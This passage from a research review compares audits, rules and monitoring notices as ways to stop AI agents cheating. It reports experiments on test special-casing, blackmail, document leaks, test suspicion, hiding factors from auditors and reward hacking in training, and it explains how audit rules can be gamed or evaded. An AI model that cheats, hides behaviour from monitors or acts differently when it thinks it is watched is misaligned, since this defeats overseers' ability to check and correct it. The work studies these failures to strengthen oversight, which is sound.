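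The content of the messages helps to explain this reversal. Most of them pointed out the faulty test, and some were addressed to "the team lead". Agents who believed that a person was reading the chat probably saw it as a place to report the problem. The drop in cheating is an exploratory result and was small, about the same as when a teammate announced that it had left the faulty test failing. Both results are easier to explain if the notice reminded agents of a human audience than if it raised the risk of a penalty.

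The strongest evidence for the reminder explanation is that rules work well without any mention of an observer. Ozer and Nti ran 280 further episodes with a short clarification that the specification takes priority, so the agent should leave a contradictory test failing and explain the conflict. None of the seven models cheated, though five of them had cheated in 88% of the matching earlier episodes. Apparently those five had been unsure which instruction took priority, or had resolved the doubt in favour of passing the tests. An auditor notice doesn't clarify the priority, so an agent that takes the tests as the final authority might still expect the auditor to approve of passing them.

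The clarification, however, included both a rule and a promise that reporting the conflict would be "an acceptable outcome", which is close to the credit for stopping that Gans and Holden recommend. The experiment therefore can't show whether the rule or the promise ended the cheating. Ghosh's rule against special-casing came without such a promise and still almost ended Sonnet's cheating, so a rule may be enough for some models.

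Rules do not work this well everywhere. In *CHEATBENCH*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave agents difficult tasks and an opportunity to cheat. For example, an agent might have to work out where a photograph was taken when a hidden file contained the coordinates. They then repeated the tests with a short reminder at the end of the instructions. The table gives the average cheating score across ten kinds of task.

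| Agent | No reminder | Reminder to do its own work | "Don't cheat!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 37% | 22% | 17% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46% | 16% | 13% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47% | 4% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 80% | 59% |

GPT-6 Astra almost stopped cheating, while Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated slightly more after the milder reminder. Claude Fable 5.1 improved a good deal on average but still opened a planted proof in 60% of the mathematics tasks after being told not to cheat. Phan and colleagues point out that spelling out a prohibition suggests that someone may be checking for that behaviour. Rules and audit notices can therefore each work partly as the other, which complicates comparing them.

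*From 8B to Frontier*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, compares a monitoring notice with a safety instruction in Anthropic's blackmail scenario and two related ones. It covers 22 models, with 100 runs for each condition. GPT-4.1 blackmailed in 91% of runs with the standard instructions, 71% when told that a compliance team would review its actions, and 9% when told not to jeopardize human safety. The post suggests that the notice and the instruction work through partly different mechanisms, because their effects differ so much in size. But the same numbers would result if the notice just conveyed the instruction more vaguely.

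Telling a model that nobody will look can also change its behavior. DeepSeek V4 Pro leaked confidential documents in 54% of runs with no statement about monitoring, 65% with the monitoring notice and 87% when told that no human would see its actions. The post attributes the 22-point gap between the last two figures to strategic concealment. But the monitoring notice did not reduce leaks below the level with no notice, and the difference between 54% and 65% could easily be chance. Most of the gap comes from the promise of privacy, which the model may have taken as permission. *Agentic Misalignment Deterrence* makes much the same promise when it states an audit probability of zero, so using that condition as the baseline may overstate how much harm the audits prevented.

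A reminder of the rule explains the coding results better than deterrence does. It explains why bare rules worked, why a notice that named no reviewer had an effect, and why cheating did not move into the private tool. Deterrence probably contributes to the blackmail results, since a reminder alone should work about as well at 5% as at 95%, unless a higher number makes the reminder more forceful. The distinction matters because a reminder requires no audits. An overseer who attributed a drop in cheating to the threat in a notice might spend money on reviews when one clear sentence would have done more.

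### Suspicion of a test

A model may also behave well because it believes that the situation is a test. *Agentic Misalignment Deterrence* included a condition that described the scenario as a behavioural evaluation. In that condition, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved about as well as it did under a high audit probability, so it may have treated the audit notice mainly as a sign that someone was watching. R1 improved somewhat. Opus 4 hardly changed, although it did respond to the stated audit probability, so suspicion of a test is a poor explanation for its behaviour.

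This result for Opus 4 seems to conflict with an earlier Anthropic finding, quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison, that the model blackmailed far more often when its reasoning described the scenario as real. But Anthropic was comparing runs by what the model wrote, and the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real may have differed in other ways. The later experiment changed the instructions and measured the effect on behavior, which is better evidence about cause. Opus 4's written view of whether a situation is real may correlate with its decision without causing it.

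The same caution applies to a result from Phan and colleagues that points in the opposite direction. Agents that voiced suspicion of an honesty test cheated in 74.6% of episodes, compared with 62.3% for those that did not. Suspicion may not have caused the extra cheating. An agent usually has to find the planted file before it can suspect a trap, and the agents that search most widely may also be most willing to use what they find. Still, the result shows that suspecting a test doesn't reliably stop a model from cheating.

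Estimates of how common such suspicion is vary enormously:

- In the blackmail scenario, *From 8B to Frontier* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the situation as a test in all 100 runs.
- In Ghosh's experiments, only 1 of 930 transcripts from the first study contained a remark that the task looked like a test or benchmark. The record left out the models' hidden reasoning, however, and Sonnet and Opus mostly wrote no visible text while they worked.
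- Ozer and Nti had a human coder and two AI judges look for signs of suspicion in a sample of 141 answers to the workplace dilemmas. The human found none and the judges found between three and six, and Ozer and Nti decided not to rely on any of these counts.

Part of this range comes from differences between scenarios. A plot in which a model discovers an executive's affair just before its own shutdown looks much more like a test than a small programming job does. The rest depends on how much of the reasoning researchers can read, so a low count is only a minimum. In simulated audits of its own models, Anthropic found signs of suspicion in some runs and drew its main case studies from the others. It said that choosing runs this way was far from enough to rule out subtler forms of suspicion.

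Suspicion of being tested may also explain the lowest blackmail rates. Five recent Claude and GPT models in *From 8B to Frontier* blackmailed in 0 or 1% of runs under every condition, including when they were told that no human would review their actions. One commenter suggested that the models had recognized the test, in which case they had no reason to believe that statement. They may instead have become unwilling to blackmail anyone. In a related scenario, GPT-5.5 considered letting an executive die in 68% of its responses but never did so. Either way, the blackmail scenario can no longer measure deterrence in these models, because they almost never blackmail anyone in it.

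Phan and colleagues' tasks would suit a new experiment better. Nine current agents' average cheating scores on these tasks ranged from 11% to 78%, so notices with different audit probabilities could change the scores substantially.

### When the agent's report decides what is audited

An overseer may use the agent's own account to choose what to audit, for example by checking the steps that a coding agent describes as risky. The agent can then avoid audits by describing fewer steps as risky. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, using models that report how much each part of a question influenced their answer.

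The model gives each part, or factor, a score from 0 to 1. To audit a factor, the verifier changes it three times, such as by replacing a number in a math problem, and measures the share of changes that alter the answer. The model's penalty is the square of the difference between its score and that share. The verifier can't test every factor, so an obvious plan is to test those with high scores more often.

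If replacing a factor changes the answer half the time, an honest score of 0.5 still has an average penalty of 0.083 when the verifier audits it, because three trials give only a rough measurement. If the verifier audits factors in proportion to their scores, a score of 0 is never audited or penalized, so the model does better by hiding the factor. If the verifier instead picks factors at random, a score of 0 has an average penalty of 0.333 when audited, four times the honest score's penalty, so the model does best by reporting the factor honestly.

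Zhang and colleagues calculated what a perfectly rational agent would do on 4,000 real examples. Under proportional audits, it reported 63% of factors truthfully and scored the other 37% as zero. Under random audits, it reported all of them truthfully. Adding a bonus for each audited factor that the agent had reported led it to claim influence for factors that had none.

Their remedy is to reserve a small share of the audits for factors chosen regardless of the scores. With a 10% share, the rational agent was truthful about 98% of the time, and this required no more audits in total. The share needed depends on the case. Suppose a question has five factors, two of which change the answer half the time while the other three never do. The paper's formula shows that honesty then beats scoring every factor zero only if the random share is above 45%. Factors that always or never change the answer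 require almost no random share because their measurements contain no error. Such factors were presumably common in the examples, which would explain why 10% was enough. An overseer with noisier audits should reserve more.

The same logic explains the seemingly contradictory result of the tax experiments, in which audits aimed at the lowest declarations made people more honest. Audits that depend on reports work when an honest report makes an audit less likely. This was true for the taxpayers, but a model that admits more influence is more likely to be audited.

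The tests with real models also provide evidence on whether language models calculate expected losses. Zhang and colleagues gave five Qwen and DeepSeek models a menu of possible reports and told them to maximize their expected reward. When the menu showed the expected reward of each report, the models had to do little more than pick the largest number, and they almost always hid their factors under proportional audits and told the truth under random ones. When the instructions described only the audit rule, the models had to work out the best report themselves, and they chose the honest report under random audits much less often. If these models rarely work out the best response to an audit rule even when the instructions describe it, a calculation of expected loss is a doubtful explanation for the effect of a one-sentence notice.

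In games of many rounds, where the models saw their score and the audit results after each round, they began to hide more factors under proportional audits. The effect was clearer for the two strongest models, Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which played 20 rounds with a running total. The gap between the two audit rules appeared early and remained stable. The models did not change between rounds, so feedback in the conversation was enough to move them towards exploiting a flaw in the rule that they had mostly not exploited on first reading.

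## Training experiments: frequent small penalties or rare large ones

Training a language model by reinforcement learning requires a score for every response, and one training run can produce hundreds of thousands of responses. Most scores therefore come from a *reward model*, which is inexpensive to run and trained to predict which responses people prefer. Audits send only some of the responses to a more reliable scorer. If the total penalty is fixed, the developer can penalize many responses a little or a few responses heavily. Frequent small penalties worked better in the main experiment on this question, although part of the difference probably had other causes.

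### How an audit changes the reward

Wang and colleagues ran their audit experiment on a 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. The low-compute scorer was a reward model built on the same base model, and the reliable score was the average from two reward models with 8 billion parameters each. They call the amount by which the low-compute score exceeds the reliable one *rent*, an economist's word for income not backed by anything of value.

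Without audits, 41% of the model's gain in the cheap reward model's score during training was rent. The cheap reward model couldn't check facts and gave higher scores to confident detail. When asked about studies, laws and companies that don't exist, the trained model invented details 97% of the time, up from 83% before training.

When audits are added, an unaudited response keeps its cheap score, and an audited one gets

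reliable score − F × (rent − tolerance),

with no fine if the rent is below the tolerance. F sets the severity of the fine. Wang and colleagues set the tolerance so that 90% of the responses before training fell below it.

The experiments compared three settings in which the audit probability times the penalty multiplier, F, is always 1. Suppose a padded response gets 2 from the less reliable scorer and 0.5 from the reliable one, and the tolerance is 1. Its rent, the difference between the two scores, is 1.5. That exceeds the tolerance by 0.5, so the penalty if it is audited is 0.5 × F.

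| Audit rate | F | Reward if audited | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 | −24.5 | 1.47 |
| 5% | 20 | −9.5 | 1.43 |
| 20% | 5 | −2.0 | 1.20 |

The average fine is 0.5 in every row, but the average reward still falls as audits become more frequent, because each audit also replaces the inflated score of 2 with the reliable score of 0.5. An honest response that scores 1.3 with both scorers would earn less than the padded one at the first two audit rates and more at 20%. The incentives therefore differ slightly across the three settings, which matters when interpreting the results.

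### What frequent audits improved

The reliable score affected training, so it was no longer a neutral measure of the outcome. Wang and colleagues instead had two models from Google's Gemma 4 family judge each trained model's responses against the starting model's on 300 prompts. The table shows how often the judges preferred the trained model, averaged over two or three runs.

| Condition | Audit rate | F | Win rate | Share of gain that was rent |
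|---|---|---|---|---|
| No audits | 0% | – | 66.6% | 41% |
| Random audits | 2% | 50 | 67.2% | 20% |
| Random audits | 5% | 20 | 70.9% | 21% |
| Random audits | 20% | 5 | 71.4% | 11% |
| Random audits, no fine | 5% | 0 | 68.0% | 37% |
| Threshold-based audits | 8.2% | 20 | 73.1% | 5% |
| Reliable score for everything | 100% | 0 | 75.7% | −26% |

(The last figure is negative because the reliable score rose more than the cheap one.)

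Across the three settings with equal expected fines, the win rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the audit rate (95% confidence interval: 1.6 to 6.5). Rare, severe audits halved the share of rent but barely improved the responses. Nearly all of the improvement came between audit rates of 2% and 5%. Raising the rate from 5% to 20% quadrupled the number of audits and added half a percentage point.

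Wang and colleagues partly blame noise in the training signal. For each prompt, the model writes eight responses, and the training algorithm compares the reward of each with the average of the other seven. The bigger the difference, the harder the update pushes the model towards or away from that response.

Suppose all eight responses are the padded one from the example, and an audit picks one of them. With F at 50, the audited response is 26.5 below the others. The other seven are just as bad, but each is 3.8 above the average of the rest, so the update makes them more likely. With F at 5, the differences are only −4 and +0.6. These errors cancel out over enough updates, because an audit is equally likely to pick any of the eight. But a run had only 600 updates, with about ten audits per update at the 2% rate. In the actual runs, the most extreme difference was −28.7 with 2% audits, −7.5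 with 20% audits and −1.3 with none, so a few fined responses dominated the updates.

Noise of this kind can make rare, severe fines less effective even for a model that lacks the preference for risk that Becker's explanation requires. People who learn from experience can show the same pattern. In *Causal inference and cognitive-behavioral integration deficits drive stable variation*, participants avoided the punished option more when punishment was mild and frequent than when it was severe and infrequent.

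Many developers use a training method that also divides these differences by the spread of rewards among the eight responses. In the example, the audited response would then get about −2.6 whether F was 5 or 50, so a larger fine could no longer make up for rarer audits. Wang and colleagues left out this division. Rare, severe audits might do even worse with it, but the researchers did not test this.

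### Fines or better scores

In the condition with no fine, audits only replaced some of the less reliable scores with reliable ones. At a 5% audit rate, this raised the win rate by 1.4 points, compared with 4.3 points when there was also a fine. Wang and colleagues conclude that deterrence accounts for most of the effect.

That is reasonable at 5%, but they had no such comparison at 20%, where audits replace four times as many scores. If each extra replacement helps less than the one before, the results at 5% and 100% imply that 20% audits without a fine would have raised the win rate by 2.6 to 5.6 points. With a fine, the gain was 4.8 points. More than half of the benefit of frequent audits, and possibly all of it, may therefore have come from better scores.

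The step from 2% to 5% is better evidence for frequent fines, since replaced scores can explain at most 1.4 points of the 3.7-point difference. But the direction of the experiment's result is still easier to believe than its size. The three runs at 5% varied a good deal, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points, and the reliable scorers rated the 2% and 5% models about equally. The experiment also tested only one expected fine, which Wang and colleagues chose after short pilot runs.

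Other evidence suggests that audits can help without large fines if they are frequent enough. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) trained a model with half a billion parameters against a verifier that rewarded hacks and correct answers equally. Auditing accepted responses and using the results to correct the training reduced hacks and increased correct answers at audit rates of 25%, 50% and 100%, all well above 2%.

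### Audits triggered by a threshold

Wang and colleagues also tried a *targeted audit*, which picks responses by a rule instead of at random. A second low-compute reward model, from a different model family, also scored each response. They audited a response whenever the first model's score exceeded the second's by more than a fixed threshold, which would have selected 5% of responses before training.

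The threshold rule produced the highest win rate of any partial audit, about 2 points above random audits at 5%, though the interval for the difference ran from −1.0 to 5.3. But training increased the disagreement between the two reward models, and the rule ended up auditing 8.2% of responses. The win rate rose by 0.28 points per thousand audits with random audits at 5%, and by 0.26 with the threshold rule. Wang and colleagues therefore call random audits just as efficient. Random audits also have a predictable workload.

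The per-audit figures probably understate the threshold rule's advantage, because additional random audits brought much smaller gains. Even 20% random audits didn't reach the win rate that the threshold rule reached with 8.2%. But the reliable scorers rated the model trained under this rule no higher than the one trained without audits, so it is unclear how much better its responses really were.

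A model can also exploit a known threshold. Economists look for this behavior among taxpayers by checking for *bunching*, an unusually large number of people just below a threshold. Wang and colleagues applied the same test to training responses. Under the threshold rule, there were 3.7% more responses just below the threshold than a smooth curve would predict, compared with 0.1% under random audits. The interval for the 3.6-point difference runs from −0.2 to 7.6 and includes zero, so the result is at most a first sign of gaming. The audit rate rose during training, so the model was not escaping audits on a large scale. Other experiments, including *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, test different rules for choosing what to audit.

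### When the auditor is also in training

In the experiments above, the developer fixed the audit rule. Agarwal and colleagues also train the auditor, so its audit rate depends on its own rewards.

The solver is indifferent between good and bad answers when its deterrence margin, the audit probability times the reward gap r_A − r_M minus the extra gain Ω, is zero. That gives

audit probability = Ω/(r_A − r_M).

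The auditor earns r_catch for catching a bad answer and loses r_fp for challenging a good one. It also pays r_audit for every audit. If a share a of the answers is good, an audit earns on average (1 − a) × r_catch − a × r_fp − r_audit. Setting this to zero gives

a = (r_catch − r_audit)/(r_catch + r_fp).

Suppose Ω is 1, the solver's reward gap is 5, r_catch is 1, r_fp is 0.2 and r_audit is 0.1. The auditor then checks 20% of the answers, and 75% of all answers are good. Doubling the reward gap to 10 halves the audit rate to 10% but leaves the share of good answers at 75%, because the gap doesn't appear in the second formula. Tsebelis described the same paradox for criminal penalties. To get more good answers, the developer has to change the auditor's rewards. For example, doubling r_catch to 2 raises the share to 86%.

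Two models that learn in small steps may never settle at this equilibrium, because each keeps adjusting to the other's latest behaviour. The developer would rather have good answers and no audits, but that state can't last under fixed rewards, because bad answers earn more reward once the audits stop. Agarwal and colleagues therefore keep changing the rewards to hold the two models near that state.

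### Fewer wrong programs

Agarwal and colleagues tested this on programming problems with two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 coding model. The solver either wrote a program or declined. The auditor read each program and either wrote one test meant to expose a bug or stayed silent. After every 75 updates to each model, a controller picked one of eight reward tables, favouring those that had recently produced the best results on separate problems.

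In this experiment, a hallucination is a wrong program that the solver submits instead of declining. Over training, hallucinations fell from 61.9% to 28.6% of all samples. The best comparison run, which kept the controller's default reward table throughout, ended at 59.8%, so the changing rewards brought a relative reduction of 52%. On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent contest problems, the hallucination rate was 56.75%, a relative reduction of 32% from the 84% rate of a different comparison run, in which every reward was 0 or 1.

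Much of this improvement came from declining to answer. On LiveCodeBench the solver produced fewer correct programs overall than it did in the run with 0-or-1 rewards. But it mostly declined problems it would have failed. When the researchers forced it to answer those problems, 99% of its programs failed, compared with 85% when they forced it to answer everything. In another run, they trained the solver alone with a small reward for declining, and it declined 97.5% of the time, so Gans and Holden's credit for stopping can evidently produce a model that hardly attempts anything.

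The trained auditor failed in the run with the default reward table. By about halfway through training, it was staying silent 99.7% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to audits becoming less worthwhile as correct programs became common, but nearly 60% of all samples were still wrong programs. The rewards suggest a simpler explanation. The auditor lost 1 for a false alarm and 2 for an invalid test, but nothing for staying silent about a bad program, so an auditor that wasn't very good at writing tests did best by writing none. With the auditor silent, a wrong program earned the solver 0.1, the same as declining, so the solver had no reason to decline.

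It is also unclear whether the improvement came from changing the rewards. Two of the eight tables penalized wrong programs even when the auditor missed them, and no comparison run kept either of those tables fixed, so better fixed rewards might have done just as well. Penalizing the programs the auditor missed was possible only because the training procedure ran the correct tests on every program. An overseer who relies on partial audits doesn't have those test results. Each condition also had only one training run, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

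For tasks without such tests, Agarwal and colleagues propose sending a judge every answer the auditor flags, along with a random share of the answers it doesn't flag. The draw happens after both models have acted, and a missed error can lower both models' rewards, so the auditor can't protect itself by staying silent. They haven't tested this protocol, and it is also noisy. If the judge reviews 2% of the unflagged answers, each reviewed answer has to count 50 times in any estimate of how well the system works.

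Rewards for finding problems can also encourage false alarms. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. When they rewarded it for how concerning its findings looked, it learned to manufacture alarming ones. Having a judge compare pairs of investigations worked better, but they also had to include harmless models in training to keep false alarms rare.

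### Deterrence without foresight

The fines corrected the small Qwen model's behavior through training, a process that resembles natural selection more than a decision about risk. "Deterrence" is an odd word for this effect, because the model's prompts never mentioned audits and so it could not anticipate a fine.

Researchers have begun to describe training as a selection process. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which predicts how common a trait becomes from its association with reproductive success, and replaces reproductive success with reward. In a small simulated policy, traits associated with higher reward became more common, those associated with lower reward became less common, and the equation closely matched both changes. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a similar framework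 for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

A fine, however large, affects what a model learns in training only if an audit catches the behaviour. Suppose a harmful behaviour appears once in every 10,000 responses. One of Wang and colleagues' training runs produced about 307,000 responses, so the behaviour would appear about 31 times. The chance that no audit catches it is 54% with 2% audits and about 0.1% with 20% audits. A model that knew the rule and calculated its expected loss would respond equally to both schemes. For rare, serious violations, this is a stronger reason to audit often than the few points of win rate in the experiment.

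Selection has an advantage over a threat because the changes training makes to a model don't depend on the threat continuing. A calculating agent may return to its old behaviour when it learns that audits have stopped, but the Qwen model improved even on test prompts where no fine was possible.

All of this evidence comes from short tasks, in which each audit covered one response or one program. In a 20-step job, a failed audit of step 13 could lead to a penalty for that step alone or for the whole episode. Penalizing the whole episode would also push the model away from the other 19 steps, even if they were all good, which would add still more noise. Neither experiment tested how well training works with that added noise.

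The models were also small, with at most 7 billion parameters, and larger ones may anticipate the checks. OpenAI studied a stage of o3's capabilities training that came before any safety training. During this stage, the share of responses to alignment tests in which the model reasoned that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. On an impossible coding task, o3 considered whether hidden tests might run after it submitted its work. Even so, in the tests that OpenAI examined closely, the rate of misaligned actions rose or stayed about the same during this training.

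A model may even consider how a training update will change it. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned, unprompted, that an action might be reinforced and become more likely later. In the paper's examples, the model seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted. A model with worse goals could use the same reasoning to avoid penalties during training and keep those goals for later. Audits would then deter it in the ordinary sense, but only while it expected to be audited.

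## Training experiments: random or targeted checks

Which responses an overseer audits can matter more than how many. Wang and colleagues found random audits about as efficient per audit as those triggered by a threshold. But *Audit Where Hacks Pay* reports experiments in which random audits failed to stop cheating, while targeted audits almost eliminated it with half as many checks. The targeted rule exploits how a common training method compares answers.

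### How a group of answers sets the push

The training runs by Wang and colleagues used group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, then divides the difference by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. The result is the answer's *advantage*, which sets how hard training pushes the model towards that answer, or away from it if the advantage is negative.

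Suppose a program gets 3.5 if it passes the weak verifier and 0.5 if it fails, and only one of 16 passes. The average score is 0.6875 and the standard deviation is 0.75, so the one that passes has an advantage of (3.5 − 0.6875)/0.75, or 3.75. In general, if k of K answers pass, each of them has an advantage of

√((K − 1)(K − k)/(K × k)).

The scores 3.5 and 0.5 cancel out, so only the number of passes matters.

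| Answers that pass, out of 16 | Advantage of each |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75 |
| 4 | 1.68 |
| 8 | 0.97 |
| 12 | 0.56 |
| 16 | 0 |

An uncaught hack counts as a pass, so training reinforces it most when few other answers pass and not at all when they all pass.

The reward for a caught hack also affects training. Suppose four of the 16 answers pass, all four are hacks, and audits catch them all. If each hack then gets 0.5, like any other failure, all 16 scores are equal and every advantage is zero, so training neither encourages nor discourages the hacks. With what the researchers call a reflected penalty, each caught hack instead gets −2.5, which is as far below 0.5 as 3.5 is above it, and its advantage changes from +1.68 to −1.68.

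### Auditing where few answers pass

*Audit Where Hacks Pay* tests these ideas in two environments. In one, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved programming problems from LeetCode. The weak verifier would run a test function supplied by the model instead of the problem's own tests, so the model could pass by writing an easy test. The strong verifier ran the real tests. In the other, Countdown-Code, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model had to combine given numbers into an expression that equalled a target. The model could cheat by changing the target in its own solution file. The strong verifier checked the expression against the original numbers and target.

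The researchers trained each model without audits until about a quarter of its answers were hacks, then for 40 more steps under various audit rules. They could audit 33% of the answers that passed the weak verifier in LeetCode and 28% in Countdown-Code. A caught hack received the reflected penalty, which was −2.5 in LeetCode and −0.8 in Countdown-Code. In Countdown-Code, a pass received a reward of 1.2 and a failure 0.2.

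In each batch, the targeted rule audits every pass in the group with the fewest passes, then moves to the group with the next fewest, until the budget runs out. Suppose six groups of 16 answers have 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 and 12 passes, and all 30 passes are hacks. Without audits, the hacks' advantages add up to about +36. Ten audits cover every pass in the first four groups and reverse those hacks' advantages, which lowers the total to about −7, so training discourages hacking overall. If each group instead has a one-third chance of being fully audited, the total averages +12 and training still encourages hacking.

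The table gives the results in LeetCode, with three runs for each audit rule and one run without audits.

| Audit rule | Hacks in the last ten steps | Average number of audits |
|---|---|---|
| No audits | 53% | 0 |
| Single answers at random | 46–56% | about 2,650 |
| Whole groups at random | 36–52% | about 2,580 |
| Whole groups, fewest passes first | 0–0.2% | about 1,350 |

The targeted rule needed fewer audits partly because the budget was a share of the answers that passed, and fewer answers passed as hacks became rarer. Its audits also caught hacks more often from the start, at 55 to 63% in the first five steps compared with 44 to 46% for random groups. A problem with few passes is probably hard, which makes each pass more suspicious.

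The gap persisted on new problems, where models trained with random group audits hacked 49 to 62% of the time and those trained with targeted audits hacked at most 0.3% of the time. Both groups solved about the same share of the LeetCode problems. In the single Countdown-Code run with random group audits, the hacking rate ended at 50%, compared with 0.1% under the targeted rule, and the model's solve rate on new problems was 5 percentage points lower.

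These hack rates understate how far the habit had spread under random audits. By the end of the LeetCode runs with random group audits, the models wrote their own test function in 84 to 95% of answers. Many of those programs also passed the real tests, so an audit found nothing wrong and the answers kept their full reward. On the easiest third of new problems, these models wrote their own tests 99% of the time but hacked only 2% of the time, because their programs usually worked. On the hardest third, they hacked 32% of the time. An auditor who checks only whether the result is right will miss a bad habit until the model meets a problem it can't solve.

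### Why random audits failed

The deterrence condition explains most of the failure. On a problem the model can't solve, an uncaught hack earns 3 points more than an honest failure, and a caught hack earns 3 points less. The gain g and the sanction S are therefore equal, so random audits make hacking unprofitable only if they cover more than half of the passes. At a 33% audit rate, a hack earns an average of 3.5 − 0.33 × 6, or about 1.5, three times the reward for an honest failure. The reflected penalty also sets S equal to g in Countdown-Code, so the 28% audit rate there was too low as well.

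Becker's reasoning suggests a larger sanction. With a penalty of −11.5, S is 12 and the required audit rate falls to 20%. The researchers tried this penalty in LeetCode with a 40% audit rate, twice the apparent threshold, but random audits of whole groups still failed in both runs.

The division by the standard deviation explains why. A larger penalty moves the caught hacks further from the average, but it also increases the spread of the scores by the same factor. If audits catch all the hacks in the group with four hacks and 12 failures, each hack has an advantage of −1.68 whether the penalty is −2.5 or −11.5. In such a group, S can't effectively exceed g, and random audits of whole groups have to cover more than half of the passes however large the penalty is. (Random audits of single answers did somewhat better with the heavy penalty. They nearly eliminated hacking in one run and left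 it at 14% in the other.)

The targeted rule gets around this limit by auditing every pass in some groups, so hacks in those groups always incur the penalty. Like Lazear's announced tests, it concentrates scarce checks where they can work. Here, the audited answers are also the ones that training would otherwise reinforce most.

But the targeted rule still needs a large enough budget and a penalty. In LeetCode, it succeeded at a budget of 20% but failed at 10%, where hacking ended at 40% and 45% in two runs. A heavier penalty of −11.5 kept hacking low for about 15 steps at the 10% budget, but hacking then returned. Without the penalty, a caught hack got the same 0.5 reward as an honest failure. Under that condition, auditing the eight groups with the fewest passes at each step left hacking at 46%, slightly worse than the 42% from auditing eight random groups. Even auditing every pass did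 not reliably stop hacking without the penalty. Hacking ended at 1%, 8% and 21% in three such runs, while full audits with the penalty reduced it to zero every time.

The rule also has a weakness, because it audits the groups with the most passes last. In the runs without the penalty, the share of hacks in groups with at least 12 passes rose from about half to over 80%. The eight groups with the fewest passes then held no more hacks than randomly chosen groups. With the penalty, hacking collapsed before it spread in this way, but the experiments mostly began when only a quarter of the answers were hacks. In a trial that began 40 steps later in the unaudited training, the targeted rule with a 20% budget left hacking at 31%. An overseer who uses this rule should probably start early and keep some random audits in the groups the rule would otherwise skip, though the experiments did not test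 that mixture.

Evaluations of untrusted models under a fixed review budget also tend to favour targeting, with review usually going to the most suspicious outputs.

### Right on average, worse in training

An overseer can also make random audits equivalent, on average, to auditing everything. If each pass has a 28% chance of an audit, the overseer divides the change in a caught hack's reward by 0.28, a method called inverse-propensity weighting. In Countdown-Code, a full audit would lower a hack's reward from 1.2 to −0.8, a change of −2. Dividing by 0.28 gives −7.14, so a caught hack gets 1.2 − 7.14, or −5.94. The average reward for a hack is then 0.72 × 1.2 + 0.28 × (−5.94), or −0.8, the same as under full auditing.

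With these larger penalties, and without dividing by the standard deviation, random audits were effective against hacking, which ended below 1% in all three runs. This is strong evidence that the smaller penalty was a major reason for the earlier failure. But the resulting models' solve rate on new problems was 6 to 12 percentage points lower than that of models trained under the targeted rule with about the same number of audits.

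The large penalties make individual updates noisy, as the severe fines did for Wang and colleagues. For example, an audit might catch one hack in a group of eight answers with four hacks and four honest failures. Without the division, the caught hack has an advantage of about −5.7, each uncaught hack has +1.4 and each honest failure has +0.4. A full audit would have given every hack −0.5 and every failure +0.5. So this update pushes the model towards three of the four hacks, and does so more strongly than it pushes towards honest failure. Other draws compensate, but each update changes the model that writes the next batch of answers.

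Dividing by the standard deviation makes this worse. In a group of eight, no advantage can be lower than about −2.47, so the caught hack gets −2.42 instead of its full penalty, while each uncaught hack gets +0.59. The penalty no longer makes up for the missed hacks, so the correction is wrong even on average. The one run that combined this weighting with the division ended with 19% hacks.

To find out whether the intended reward or the noise caused the problem, the researchers compared the targeted rule with full audits, which have the same intended reward but no random selection. The targeted rule used only 28% as many audits, but across three runs the two differed by at most about 2 percentage points on new problems, so the intended reward was not the cause. A second method that was right on average, which corrected the advantages of whole groups at random, again solved 8 to 12 points fewer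 problems than the targeted rule. Most of that loss disappeared when the researchers raised the audit probability for groups with few passes and kept the correction right on average, although they tried this only once.

Choosing at random which answers to audit therefore reduced accuracy, but the researchers couldn't identify which part of the noise was responsible. One possible source is the random choice of which similar hacks in a group to audit. In a separate analysis of single updates in LeetCode, they audited only part of each group and swapped the penalty between its hacks. The effect on hacking typically varied by about the same amount as the update's average net effect, or by about twice as much, depending on how they sampled the answers. The targeted rule avoids this source of noise because it almost always audits either every pass in a group or none.

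The sums of advantages still helped predict which designs would work. The researchers calculated the sum for hacks on about 1,000 prompts before training, and its sign correctly predicted in 33 of 39 runs whether hacking would nearly disappear or persist. The size of the sum was less informative. One rule had a better sum than the targeted rule but did worse in training.

### What the training record leaves out

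*Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves that looking for signs of hacking in the training data can't replace audits if the only evidence about correctness is the weak verifier's verdicts.

The argument compares a case where every answer the verifier accepts is correct with one where some accepted answers are hacks. The verifier gives the same rewards in both cases, so a model that starts from the same point and makes the same random choices writes the same answers and receives the same updates. Every reward, parameter and statistic in the training record is therefore identical, and any alarm that sounds in the second case would also sound in the first, where it would be false.

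Even if some accepted answers are known to be hacks, this record alone doesn't show which ones, because any accepted answer could be either correct or a hack with the same record. The correct answers and the hacks could also be switched without changing the record, so no change to training based only on this record can guarantee fewer hacks without risking fewer correct answers.

This result concerns guarantees and assumes that the developer knows nothing else about the task. A person who sees that a LeetCode answer defines its own tests has good reason to be suspicious, because they know what the task requires. The rewards don't contain that information, but an audit provides it for one answer at a time.

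### Random audits that worked

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* then uses audits to correct training directly. In its language-model experiment, a half-billion-parameter Qwen2 model had to use a table to replace each of six digits with two new ones. The verifier checked only the last two of the 12 digits in the answer. Every prompt included a hint with the correct last pair and a wrong beginning, so the model could pass by copying the hint.

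The correction has three steps:

1. Audit each accepted answer with a fixed probability, and give each hack found a weight of 1 divided by that probability. At 25%, each one counts as four.
2. Use these weighted hacks to estimate which change in the model's parameters would make hacks more likely.
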